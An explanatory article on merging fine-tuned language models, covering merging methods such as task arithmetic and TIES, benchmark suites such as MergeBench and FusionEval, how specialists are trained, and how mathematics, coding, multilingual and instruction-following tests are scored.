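# Measuring what merged language models gain and lose across multilingual, mathematics, coding and safety tasks

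## What model merging is and what a test of it compares

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. With large language models, the usual aim is to combine skills from separate rounds of training. For example, if one copy of a model learns mathematics and another learns to write code, merging them produces a single model of the same size that should be able to do both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the merged model takes no more computing power to run than one of the original models, whereas an ensemble has to run every model and pool the answers. Merging also doesn't require collecting all the training data in one place. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for merged models,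 gives two examples from production. Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 that it had trained with different settings, and Cohere built its Command A model by combining separately trained specialists.

The arithmetic of merging is easy, but predicting how much of each skill the merged model will keep is much harder. For now, the only way to find out is to test the model.

### From a base model to a merged one

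Every merge starts from a base model, from which all the models being merged were trained. The base model may be a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has also been trained to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example prompts paired with the desired answers. A copy of the base model fine-tuned this way for one category of task, such as coding, is a specialist, though many papers call it an expert. Subtracting the base model's weights from the specialist's, weight by weight, gives the change that fine-tuning made. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference a task vector. A merged model's weights are calculated from the weights of several specialists.

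The shared base model matters because two networks trained from scratch may compute much the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated parts. Copies of one base model keep the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes their weights only a little. According to a bound given by Song and Zheng, if the loss (the error that training minimises) is smooth enough, the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between their weights. The bound therefore guarantees little for specialists whose weights are far apart.

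The weight changes also have to be measured from the right ancestor. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked with a coding model whose direct parent is Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When they measured the model's weight changes from Llama 2 instead, deleted a random tenth of them and scaled up the rest, its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 63.41% to zero. They could usually delete 90% of the changes with little effect when they measured them from a model's direct parent.

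### A merge of three weights

Suppose a base model has just three weights, all equal to 1.0, and two specialists descend from it. The numbers are invented.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Coding specialist | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Coding task vector | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
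| Merged by plain averaging | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Merged by task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two task vectors have the same sign for weight 1, which both rounds of training raised, and opposite signs for weight 2. Only training on the coding data changed weight 3.

Plain averaging takes the mean of the n specialists, whose weights are θ₁ to θₙ:

merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

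Papers often call this a model soup, after *Model soups* (2022), which averaged several fine-tuned versions of a model to get a better one. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors τ₁ to τₙ to the base weights θ₀, after multiplying their sum by a merging coefficient λ:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Averaging is the special case λ = 1/n. In practice researchers try several values of λ on validation data and keep the best.

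No value of λ suits all three weights in the example. At λ = 0.5, which for two specialists is the plain average, weight 1 lands between the specialists but weight 3 gets only half of its change. At λ = 1, weight 3 gets its full change but weight 1 overshoots both specialists. Weight 2 is a bigger problem because its two changes add up to +0.2, so any positive λ moves it up, away from the coding specialist's value. If good code depends on that weight being low, the merged model will write worse code than the coding specialist did. This loss in one skill, caused by merging in a specialist for another, is called interference.

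### What the other methods change

Most later methods are meant to reduce this damage. The survey *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) expresses weight-level merging in general as the base weights plus a sum of task vectors, each of which the method may first alter and then multiply by its own coefficient.

- **TIES**, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, drops the smallest changes in each task vector, decides for every weight whether the remaining changes add up to a rise or a fall, and averages only those that go the winning way. In the example (skipping the first step, with λ = 1) weight 2 becomes 1.6: mathematics gets its whole change and coding gets nothing.
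- **DARE**, the method of Yu and colleagues, deletes each change with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p, so that every change keeps its expected size. Task arithmetic or TIES then merges the thinned task vectors.
- **Fisher merging**, from Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, is an average in which a specialist's value for a weight counts in proportion to that weight's estimated importance to the specialist. If weight 2 were three times as important for coding as for mathematics, it would end at 0.85 instead of 1.1.
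- **RegMean**, from Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, looks at outputs. For each linear layer it solves a least-squares problem, W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ, to find the weights W that best reproduce what each specialist's layer Wᵢ does with that specialist's own inputs Xᵢ.
- **Localize-and-Stitch**, from He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, searches for the roughly 1% of weights that recover over 99% of a specialist's performance and transfers only those to the base model, averaging where two specialists claim the same weight. The 1% may not carry over to larger models. For a simpler variant that keeps the biggest changes, the MergeBench team had to retain more than 10%.

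TIES, like any such rule, can set weight 2 to favour one skill or to a value in between, but it cannot keep both 1.6 and 0.6.

Such conflicts also occur in real models. Yadav, Tam and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of changes in each of eleven task vectors and still found weights on which the signs disagreed, even between just two models. The share of weights with conflicting signs grew as they added more models. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of image classifiers are nearly at right angles to one another, and speculated that this is why they can be added with so little interference. The two findings are compatible because a right angle between whole vectors is weak evidence about single weights. The toy task vectors are exactly at right angles (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0) because the agreement on weight 1 offsets the conflict on weight 2.

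Not every conflict does harm, and the weights alone don't show which ones do. Keeping only the top 20% of changes left the specialists' performance almost unchanged, so many conflicts must fall on changes that neither skill needs. Others do harm. When He, Hu and colleagues merged specialists for two text tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question) and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), plain averaging noticeably lowered the scores on both. Merging smaller regions with less overlap reduced the damage.

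### Three yardsticks

A merged model's score means little without reference scores to compare it with. Results on eight image-classification tasks are a convenient example because all the reference scores are available for one small model, the ViT-B/32 version of the image model CLIP.

| Model | Average accuracy, eight image tasks |
|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3% |
| Merged with TIES | 73.6% |
| One model trained jointly on all eight tasks | 88.9% |
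| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% |

The first figure comes from Ilharco and colleagues and the other three from Yadav, Tam and colleagues.

Comparing the merged model with the base model shows whether the merge added any skill. Here it added about 25 points. The comparison matters most when the base model is already good, because a merged model can then score well without keeping anything its specialists learned. The base model is also the natural reference for tasks that no specialist trained on. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, use it for those tasks, and divide the merged model's score by the specialist's score only on tasks that the specialists trained on.

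Comparing a merged model with each specialist shows how much of a skill it kept, and most papers report this as a ratio, the normalised accuracy. In the table, the merge falls 17 points short of the specialists. This comparison can mislead when the specialist is weak. Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model, WizardLM-13B, with a coding model and reported a relative gain of 19.57% over the coding model on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The merged model solved 33.0% of them and the coding model 27.6%, but WizardLM alone solved 34.0%, slightly more than the merge. The coding specialist was weak, as the researchers suspected. It therefore helps to test every specialist on every skill, and Jin and colleagues report the best single model alongside their merges.

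Comparison with a jointly trained model, one fine-tuned on the data of all categories together, addresses the more practical question of whether merging is worth choosing when the data are available. It also helps to find the cause of a loss. A joint model of the same size reaches 88.9% in the table, so one network of this size can learn all eight tasks, and the merge's 15-point shortfall is due to merging. Jin and colleagues expected joint training to be an upper bound, but later measurements do not always support this. Much depends on how the joint model was trained. *FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trains it on a random 70% of each specialist's data, which makes it a somewhat weaker baseline than a model trained on the full set.

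### How the tests moved on from image classifiers

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues tested merging on eight tasks ranging from satellite images to traffic signs. Merged pairs of task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. For text, they used standard classification tasks and T5-base, which is small by today's standards. Many later papers adopted this set-up.

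Two evaluations from 2024 widened the testing of merged models, according to the related-work survey in MergeBench. FusionBench added image tasks such as scene understanding, and used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for language tasks. Tam and colleagues tested whether merging lets a model combine skills, for example by performing a task in a language in which it was never trained on that task. Their language tasks were still conventional, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

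He, Zeng and colleagues object that tasks of this kind are narrow and that a model can often solve them by shallow pattern recognition or memory, so they fail to reveal the interference between stronger and more specialised models. A plausible explanation is that a sentiment classifier picks one of only a few labels, so a small change to its weights will seldom change its answer. A solution to a mathematics problem or a working program runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens, and one bad step can make the whole result wrong.

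The older tasks did show plenty of interference in small models. In tests by Yadav, Tam and colleagues, plain averaging lowered T5-large's mean score from 88.8 to 59.6. But the tasks could not separate good merges from bad ones once the models were strong. Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, on tasks such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. Merging eight specialists kept only 39% of their performance when they were built on the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, but 86% when they were built on its instruction-tuned version. With the instruction-tuned 64-billion-parameter model, the merges came close to the specialists, and the four methods tested gave much the same results. A practitioner might conclude that merging large models loses almost no performance and that the choice of method hardly matters.

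Earlier results on harder tasks had already given reason for doubt. In 2023 Yu and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge three 13-billion-parameter models specialized in following instructions, mathematics and code. The score for following instructions rose from 67.2 to 69.0, but accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by almost a third, from 14.02% to 9.88%. These models were smaller than the largest PaLM-2 and came from another family, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of task difficulty.

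MergeBench (2025) tests merging on mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding, safety and instruction following. It has a separate specialist in each skill for each of eight base models, which come from the Llama and Gemma families and have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and it runs eight merging methods on all of them. The same team trained all 40 specialists using common procedures, so differences between merges do not simply reflect the uneven quality of models found online.

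FusionEval followed in October 2026. Cai, Gu and colleagues train their specialists on newer Qwen3 models as well as a Llama model. They include long written-out reasoning and tool use (calls to outside software), which earlier suites had barely covered, and report each merge's worst result alongside its average. Their five categories are mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, so MergeBench remains the broader test of how merging affects languages other than English and a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

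## How the specialist models to be merged are produced

Most papers score a merged model against its specialists, so how researchers obtain the specialists affects all the results. Some papers, including MergeBench and FusionEval, train all their own specialists. Others use models that different people have fine-tuned and published. Using published models is closer to what most practitioners do, but it gives researchers much less control over what each model has learned and how well.

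### MergeBench's 40 specialists

MergeBench's eight base models are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All 40 specialists, one for each base model and category, are published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The team chose the categories by three criteria. They had to be widely used to evaluate language models and cover a broad range of skills. They had to depend on what a model learns after pretraining, which merging is supposed to combine. Training for them also had to leave the model's structure unchanged, because models with different structures cannot be merged weight by weight. Work with very long documents fails the last criterion because it often requires changes to the positional embeddings (the part of a model that encodes each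 token's position in the text).

Hugging Face hosts many fine-tuned models, but He and colleagues give several reasons for not using them. The models vary widely in quality and documentation, and many descend from older base models such as Llama 2. Good public specialists are easy to find for mathematics and code but scarce for languages other than English. Many public models have also learned several skills at once, which makes it hard to trace a loss in the merged model to any one of its sources. Two models with the same ancestor may also differ in architecture or in how they split text into tokens.

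All 40 specialists go through SFT, with two passes over the training data and 128 examples per weight update. The amount of data differs greatly between categories. The last column of the table is calculated from these settings and assumes each example counts separately towards the 128.

| Category | Training data | Examples | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DART-Math, problems selected with regard to difficulty | 591,000 | about 9,200 |
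| Safety | WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, harmful and harmless prompts | 348,000 | about 5,400 |
| Coding | Magicoder, problems generated from real code | 110,000 | about 1,700 |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 persona data, requests with precise constraints | 29,900 | about 470 |
| Multilingual | Aya, human-curated data in 65 languages | 5,940 | about 93 |

For mathematics, the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models get a second round of training on 72,400 competition problems, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones in the group more likely. He and colleagues added this round because separate teams would in practice use different training methods for different skills. But the larger models also have a learning rate five times as high as the smaller ones, so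 comparing merges of small and large models partly means comparing training recipes.

### Why uneven training matters

The mathematics specialist is trained on about 100 times as many examples as the multilingual one. The multilingual specialist's 5,940 examples would come to about 91 per language if they were spread evenly over Aya's 65 languages.

This difference in the number of updates probably affects the merge. Ninety-odd updates will usually change the weights less than nine thousand would, and task arithmetic multiplies all the task vectors by the same coefficient, so the larger changes dominate the sum. TIES has a similar bias, since larger changes count for more when it chooses whether to raise or lower each weight.

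Uneven training also affects how the merge is judged. A barely trained specialist is still close to the base model, so a merged model can match it just by keeping the base model's abilities.

Figures from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, show how this can happen. They took Llama-3.2-3B specialists in MergeBench's five categories and tested each one on every skill. All figures in the table are percentages. The multilingual column is the mean of three translated multiple-choice tests, and the safety column is the refusal rate on the harmful prompts of HarmBench.

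| Specialist | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval+) | Instructions (IFEval) | Multilingual | Safety (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **68.2** | 28.7 | 19.6 | 39.8 | 34.4 |
| Coding | 25.6 | **41.5** | 17.7 | **41.5** | 24.4 |
| Instruction following | 19.4 | 29.3 | **35.1** | 40.2 | 33.8 |
| Multilingual | 6.1 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 40.9 | 21.6 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 22.0 | 16.1 | 40.4 | **89.1** |

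(The row labels follow the scores. Under the numbering in the paper's text, the "mathematics" specialist would be the best programmer and poor at mathematics.)

Four of the five specialists clearly lead in their own category, but the multilingual specialist scores slightly below the coding specialist on the multilingual tests, and the whole multilingual column spans less than two points. Wang and colleagues also merged the coding and mathematics specialists without the multilingual one, and the result scored 41.2% on the multilingual tests. Measured against the multilingual specialist, this merge would appear to have kept all of that specialist's skill, even though the specialist was not part of it.

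The problem is smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the multilingual specialist leads on all three translated tests. It scores 54.0% on the translated version of the knowledge test MMLU, against 50.1% for the next best. These figures show why the multilingual specialist's scores need checking against those of the other specialists before anyone uses it as a standard, though they don't directly measure MergeBench's own pool, and a small training set doesn't prove that a specialist is weak.

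For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the training more uniform. They trained nine specialists from each of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five specialists were for branches of mathematics, three for sciences and one for code. All nine had the same training settings, and a single model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions they learned from, to keep the quality consistent. The researchers note that changing the specialists' quality, or the amount of text they train on, would shift the curves fitted to the results.

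### FusionEval's pools and a check for specialisation

Cai and colleagues built three pools of five specialists, starting from the pretrained versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their training sets are much closer in size than MergeBench's:

- mathematics: 334,100 examples
- code: 300,000
- science: 249,900
- tool use: 198,600
- instruction following: 179,800

SFT for every specialist targets five passes over the data, with 256 examples per update. Even the smallest dataset gives about 3,500 updates, so every specialist gets more training than MergeBench's multilingual one.

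The examples are also longer. The mathematics, code and science specialists learn from long written-out reasoning, and Cai and colleagues discarded only samples of more than 32,000 tokens, whereas MergeBench's training sequences had at most 4,096. Before training, they removed the only example that exactly matched a test question, which was in the tool-use data. Exact matching cannot detect paraphrases or questions that the base model saw in pretraining.

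Cai and colleagues ran each specialist on every benchmark to check whether it was specialised. The table gives the Qwen3-4B specialists' percentage scores on one benchmark per category: AIME 2024 for competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench v5 for programming, GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science, IFEval for following instructions and BFCLv3 for calling software functions.

| Specialist | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | BFCLv3 |
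|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **73.4** | 21.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 29.7 |
| Code | 46.5 | **44.4** | 31.8 | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| Science | 47.5 | 15.6 | **51.9** | 44.6 | 29.8 |
| Instruction following | 16.7 | 14.2 | 20.2 | **86.0** | 29.8 |
| Tool use | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 51.7 | **66.0** |

In each column, the specialist trained for that skill should come first by a clear margin, and all five do.

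The runner-up's score shows how much of a skill the merged model could get from the other specialists. The code and science specialists reach almost 50% on AIME without having trained on the mathematics set, perhaps because practice in long reasoning carries over. A merged model that scores 47% there may have kept nothing from the mathematics specialist. Tool use is easier to interpret because every other specialist scores about 30%, so anything well above that almost certainly came from the tool-use specialist.

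How much the specialists' skills overlap depends on the base model. On Qwen3-8B, the tool-use specialist scores 46.7% in science, only about six points behind the science specialist. On Llama-3.2-3B, the skills overlap much less. The mathematics specialist scores 32.2% on AIME 2024 and no other specialist exceeds 5.0%, while the code specialist scores 21.8% on LiveCodeBench and no other exceeds 2.1%. The training data for each category are the same in all three pools. The overlap is probably greater on Qwen3 because those models already had more mathematics and coding ability before fine-tuning, which even training on another subject could bring out.

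The check would be stronger with a row for the base model. A specialist can score higher than the other four in its own skill without having improved, if their training made them worse at that skill.

### Pools of public models

A practitioner who downloads models usually gets a less orderly collection. *Model-GLUE* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assembles 16 public models, twelve of them fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the twelve range from 0% for a Wikipedia-based chatbot to 59.06% for MetaMath, and the second best scores only 24.03%. MetaMath solves under 2% of the problems on each of two programming tests. The pool therefore has one strong mathematics specialist, and many of the others are general chat models of varying quality.

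The remaining four models could not be merged with the twelve. One has a different architecture, and the other three descend from Code Llama, which differs greatly from Llama 2 after long additional pretraining. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such differences with six merging methods. Merging Llama-2-Chat with Vicuna, another fine-tuned Llama 2, produced a model that outperformed both sources. Merging Llama-2-Chat with Code Llama did not beat the better source and sometimes caused a large drop in performance. To screen out incompatible models, the researchers group candidates by the similarity of their weights and merge only within a group. They then add candidates one at a time, keeping those that improve the score on a small proxy data set.

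In their results, whether merging appears to help also depends on which public model serves as the reference. The best merge within the Llama 2 group averaged 43.56% over six benchmarks, while the best single model in the whole pool averaged 48.82%. But that model is one of the four that could not be merged. The best of the twelve mergeable models averaged 38.70%, so the merge beat all of them. The highest figure in the paper, 54.43%, comes from a system that chooses between the merged model and the unmergeable ones for each prompt. This system has to keep several complete models, so it isn't comparable with a single merged one.

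In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B), without trying to choose compatible skills. The Llama 3.2 3B pool includes five of MergeBench's specialists, as well as a model for controlling smart homes and one for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. Some models in the pool were made for directly opposed purposes, such as MergeBench's safety specialist and an "abliterated" model, which its maker edited to stop it from refusing requests.

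The researchers drew 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten models from each pool, and also merged all twelve. They applied six merging methods to the same subsets and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only 25% of the fine-tuned models beat their base model's average score, and the mean change was a loss of 1.11 percentage points.

Merging more of them with task arithmetic turned this into a small gain. On average, merges of two models matched the base model, merges of four gained 0.50 points and merges of all twelve gained 1.02. Every merge of six or more beat its base model. TIES gained only 0.13 points with twelve models. Two newer methods, which reshape the main directions of the weight changes before or after combining them, lost 2.36 and 5.36 points.

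Hitit and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic is the only method that reliably helps with such mixed models. However, their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. With the coefficient of 1 they used, this is plain averaging, so a merge of twelve models contains a twelfth of each model's changes. They found that the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so much of their content cancelled out and the average stayed close to the base model. This helps explain why the merges were safe and gained so little.

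The paper also reports that these merges beat the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four base models. This result is doubtful because the same table lists between 17% and 75% of the individual models in each pool as better than the supposed best one. The comparison with the base model doesn't have this problem.

The study's benchmarks mostly test common sense, science and medical knowledge. None requires a model to write a working program or measures whether it refuses dangerous requests. A one-point gain on them shows that averaging many public models can slightly improve a general model, but not whether the merged model kept the skills of the smart-home model or the safety specialist.

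In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics and medical models. The merged model performed almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone, so they attributed the poor results of the more elaborate methods to the random mixture of models.

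## How mathematics, coding, language and tool-use skills are scored

Papers on model merging score nearly all their tests automatically. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one, runs the code the model wrote, or checks which of several fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability. The criteria for a correct answer vary a lot between tests, and some apparent losses of skill come from the scoring method. The table covers the non-safety tests MergeBench uses, plus FusionEval's tool-use test. The last column shows roughly what a model without the skill would score.

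| Test | Questions | What the model produces | What counts as correct | Score without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,320 | Written solution | Final number matches | About 0% |
| MATH | 5,000 | Written solution | Final expression matches | About 0% |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | Python function | Passes every test | About 0% |
| MBPP+ | 378 | Python function | Passes every test | About 0% |
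| Translated MMLU | About 60,000 | Probabilities of four letters | Right letter is most probable | About 25% |
| Translated ARC | 10,340 | Probabilities of the answers | Right answer is most probable for its length | About 25% |
| Translated HellaSwag | 37,350 | Probabilities of four endings | Right ending is most probable for its length | About 25% |
| IFEval | 541 | Written reply | Obeys every instruction in the prompt | Above 0%, varies |
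| BFCLv3 | 4,441 | Calls to software functions | Right function and arguments, in a readable form | Varies, about 30% on Qwen3-4B |

### Mathematics: matching the final answer

For GSM8K, MergeBench shows the model eight solved problems before the new one ("8-shot"), and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For MATH, it provides no solved examples ("0-shot"). Both tests use exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one, ignoring the reasoning. A model can therefore get full marks for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, and no marks for a good solution with a slip in its last line.

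MergeBench's training data includes a problem much like those in GSM8K. A zoo has 16 pandas, all in couples, and 25% of the couples have one baby each. Sixteen pandas make eight couples, and a quarter of eight is two, so there are 2 babies. A competition problem, also in the training data, is to find the coefficient of x²y⁶ in (3x/5 − y/2)⁸ as a common fraction. There are 28 ways to take the first term twice and the second term six times, so the coefficient is 28 × (3/5)² × (1/2)⁶ = 28 × 9/25 × 1/64 = 63/400. A program that compares only the text will mark a model's answer of 0.1575 wrong, even though it equals 63/400.

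The method of extracting the final answer from a response also affects the score. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) accepts a number that follows a row of hash signs, appears in a box or follows "the answer is". If there is none, it takes the last number in the response. These permissive rules failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of responses. On MATH, most extraction failures came from solutions without a boxed final answer.

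Papers that merge MergeBench's specialists don't all use the same scoring rules. On GSM8K, *CORAM* (2026) uses eight solved examples and strict matching, while *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) uses no examples and a more flexible answer extractor. Their GSM8K scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### Coding: passing every test

HumanEval gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. MBPP describes a short programming task in words. Both use pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests, with no partial credit for passing only some of them.

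Here is an invented problem in the style of HumanEval:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    """Return the second-largest distinct number,
    or None if there isn't one."""
```

Suppose the model completes the function with `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last number. For the list 3, 1, 2 the function correctly returns 2. For 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3, and for a list with one number it crashes. The program would pass a test suite containing only the first list.

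HumanEval+ and MBPP+ exist because of gaps like this. The original MBPP has three tests per problem, according to *OptiMer* (2026). *RegMean++* (2025) reports that HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval, and MBPP+ has 35 times as many as MBPP. The set of problems can also vary. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) counts 399 tasks in MBPP+, whereas MergeBench uses 378.

Pass@1 doesn't show why a program failed. A merged model that can no longer plan an algorithm gets the same score of zero as one that leaves out a library import.

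### Languages: choosing between translated answers

MergeBench's multilingual tests, which don't require the model to write anything, are machine translations of three English ones: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MMLU (57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law). For ARC and HellaSwag, the evaluation program attaches each possible answer to the question and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. This sum is the answer's log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model gives the answer.

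Each extra token usually lowers the sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes a correction, available in the group's widely used evaluation software, that divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length in bytes. In the following example, the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis ("Quel gaz les plantes absorbent-elles pour la photosynthèse ?"), and the log-likelihoods are invented.

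| Answer | Log-likelihood | Bytes | Log-likelihood per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| l'oxygène | **−6.0** | 10 | −0.60 |
| le dioxyde de carbone | −8.4 | 21 | **−0.40** |
| l'azote | −6.3 | 7 | −0.90 |
| l'hydrogène | −9.0 | 12 | −0.75 |

With the correction for answer length, the program takes carbon dioxide, the right answer, as the model's choice instead of oxygen. The correction can also go too far and favour long answers.

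Papers often use "normalised" for two unrelated calculations. Length-normalised accuracy divides by answer length, which affects which answer counts as the model's choice on a single question. Normalising against a specialist happens after marking, when a model's score is divided by the specialist's to compare the two. MergeBench does both with ARC and HellaSwag.

MMLU needs no length correction because the prompt lists the four answers and the model chooses only a letter. Listing the answers can also raise scores considerably. Llama 3 8B's published scores on the English version of ARC's harder set are about 60% when the program scores each answer separately and about 79% when the prompt lists them all. The test's format therefore partly explains low scores on translated ARC.

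### Why 25% can mean no skill at all

A model that guesses at random on a four-option test will score about 25%, which is the chance floor. Mathematics and coding tests have a chance floor of about zero, because a random number or program is almost never right.

Random guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, so the share of a specialist's score that a merge keeps can overstate how much skill it keeps. In Ramesh and colleagues' results, the multilingual specialist built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 46.5% on translated ARC, where guessing would score 25%. Their weakest merge scored 39.8%, which is 86% of the specialist's score but only 69% of its lead over guessing (14.8 points out of 21.5). Guessing scores almost nothing on GSM8K, so a merge that kept 86% of a specialist's score there would also keep about 86% of its lead.

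Some models score barely above chance even before merging. On one non-English version of ARC's harder set, where guessing would score about 25%, *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports 26.9% for a Llama 3.2 model and 26.6% for a Qwen2 model. In English, the same models scored 34.8% and 40.0%. Merging could remove all of such a model's ability in the tested language and lower its score by less than two points.

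### What translated tests miss

On Gemma-2-2B, as on Llama-3.2-3B, multilingual scores barely depend on which specialists are merged. Wang and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge every pair of five specialists. Only four of the ten pairs include the multilingual specialist, yet all ten scored between 48.7% and 49.0% on translated MMLU. They ranged from 43.1% to 43.7% on translated HellaSwag and from 37.2% to 38.6% on ARC. Their scores varied more on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, from 24.0% to 30.2%.

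One reason may be that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. A model can give the right French answer the highest probability and still write ungrammatical French or switch to English. *BYOL* (2026) reports scores in an added language at different merging weights. As the weight rose from 0.7 to 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, stayed at about 47%, but accuracy on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions, fell from 30% to 16%. MGSM tests mathematics as well as language, so the drop doesn't prove that the model wrote worse in that language, but it does show that a merged model can lose almost half its score on a written task while its score on a multiple-choice task barely changes.

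Translated tests also keep the subject matter of the originals. MMLU includes American history and law, and a question about the United States doesn't test knowledge of Russia just because it has been translated into Russian. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which merges models for Basque, Galician and Catalan, uses tests closer to how people use these languages. They include Basque proficiency questions, trivia and exam questions in Basque, judgements of whether Galician and Catalan sentences are acceptable, and translation. For Basque, the paper also uses a version of IFEval translated by GPT-4o and corrected by native speakers.

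Translation quality matters too. MergeBench uses translations from the Okapi project. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) found that these cover about 92% of the original questions on average across eleven languages. The study tested 19 models on both the Okapi translations and a new, nearly complete set. Every model scored higher on the new set, except one model on MMLU. The two sets don't contain exactly the same questions, so better wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the wrong answers on these tests are probably due to translation errors.

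MergeBench's range of languages is also narrow. The translated tests exist in 26 languages, but RegMean++ follows MergeBench in scoring only French, Spanish, German and Russian. The size of MergeBench's tests fits four languages, since ARC's harder set has 2,590 questions in English, and four times that is 10,360, close to the 10,340 that He and colleagues list. A merge could therefore lose all its ability in Yoruba or Basque without affecting its MergeBench multilingual score. Models tend to do fairly well in all four scored languages. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 57.7% on translated MMLU in Spanish, 56.5% in French, 55.1% in German and 53.4% in Russian, compared with 65.7% in English.

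Even if papers tested more languages, reporting only the average could hide large differences between them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on ARC's easier set in six languages: 80.3%, 62.1%, 27.3%, 26.9%, 26.1% and 6.1%. The model did well in one language and fairly well in another, but was close to or below chance in the other four. The mean of 38% hides this pattern and could be mistaken for modest ability across all six.

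### Following instructions and calling tools

IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. There are 25 types of instruction. MergeBench reports prompt-level accuracy, which counts a reply as correct only if it obeys every instruction in its prompt. A reply that follows two of three instructions therefore scores zero, while instruction-level accuracy would count two successes out of three.

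The program doesn't check the quality of the reply, so nonsense would pass if it had the right length and no commas. A model can also satisfy some instructions by accident, so the floor is above zero (16% to 20% for the Llama-3.2-3B specialists trained for other skills).

FusionEval tests tool use with BFCLv3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and must produce a runnable call with the right function name and arguments. In longer tasks, it also receives the result of each call and must continue from there. Every question counts equally towards the final score.

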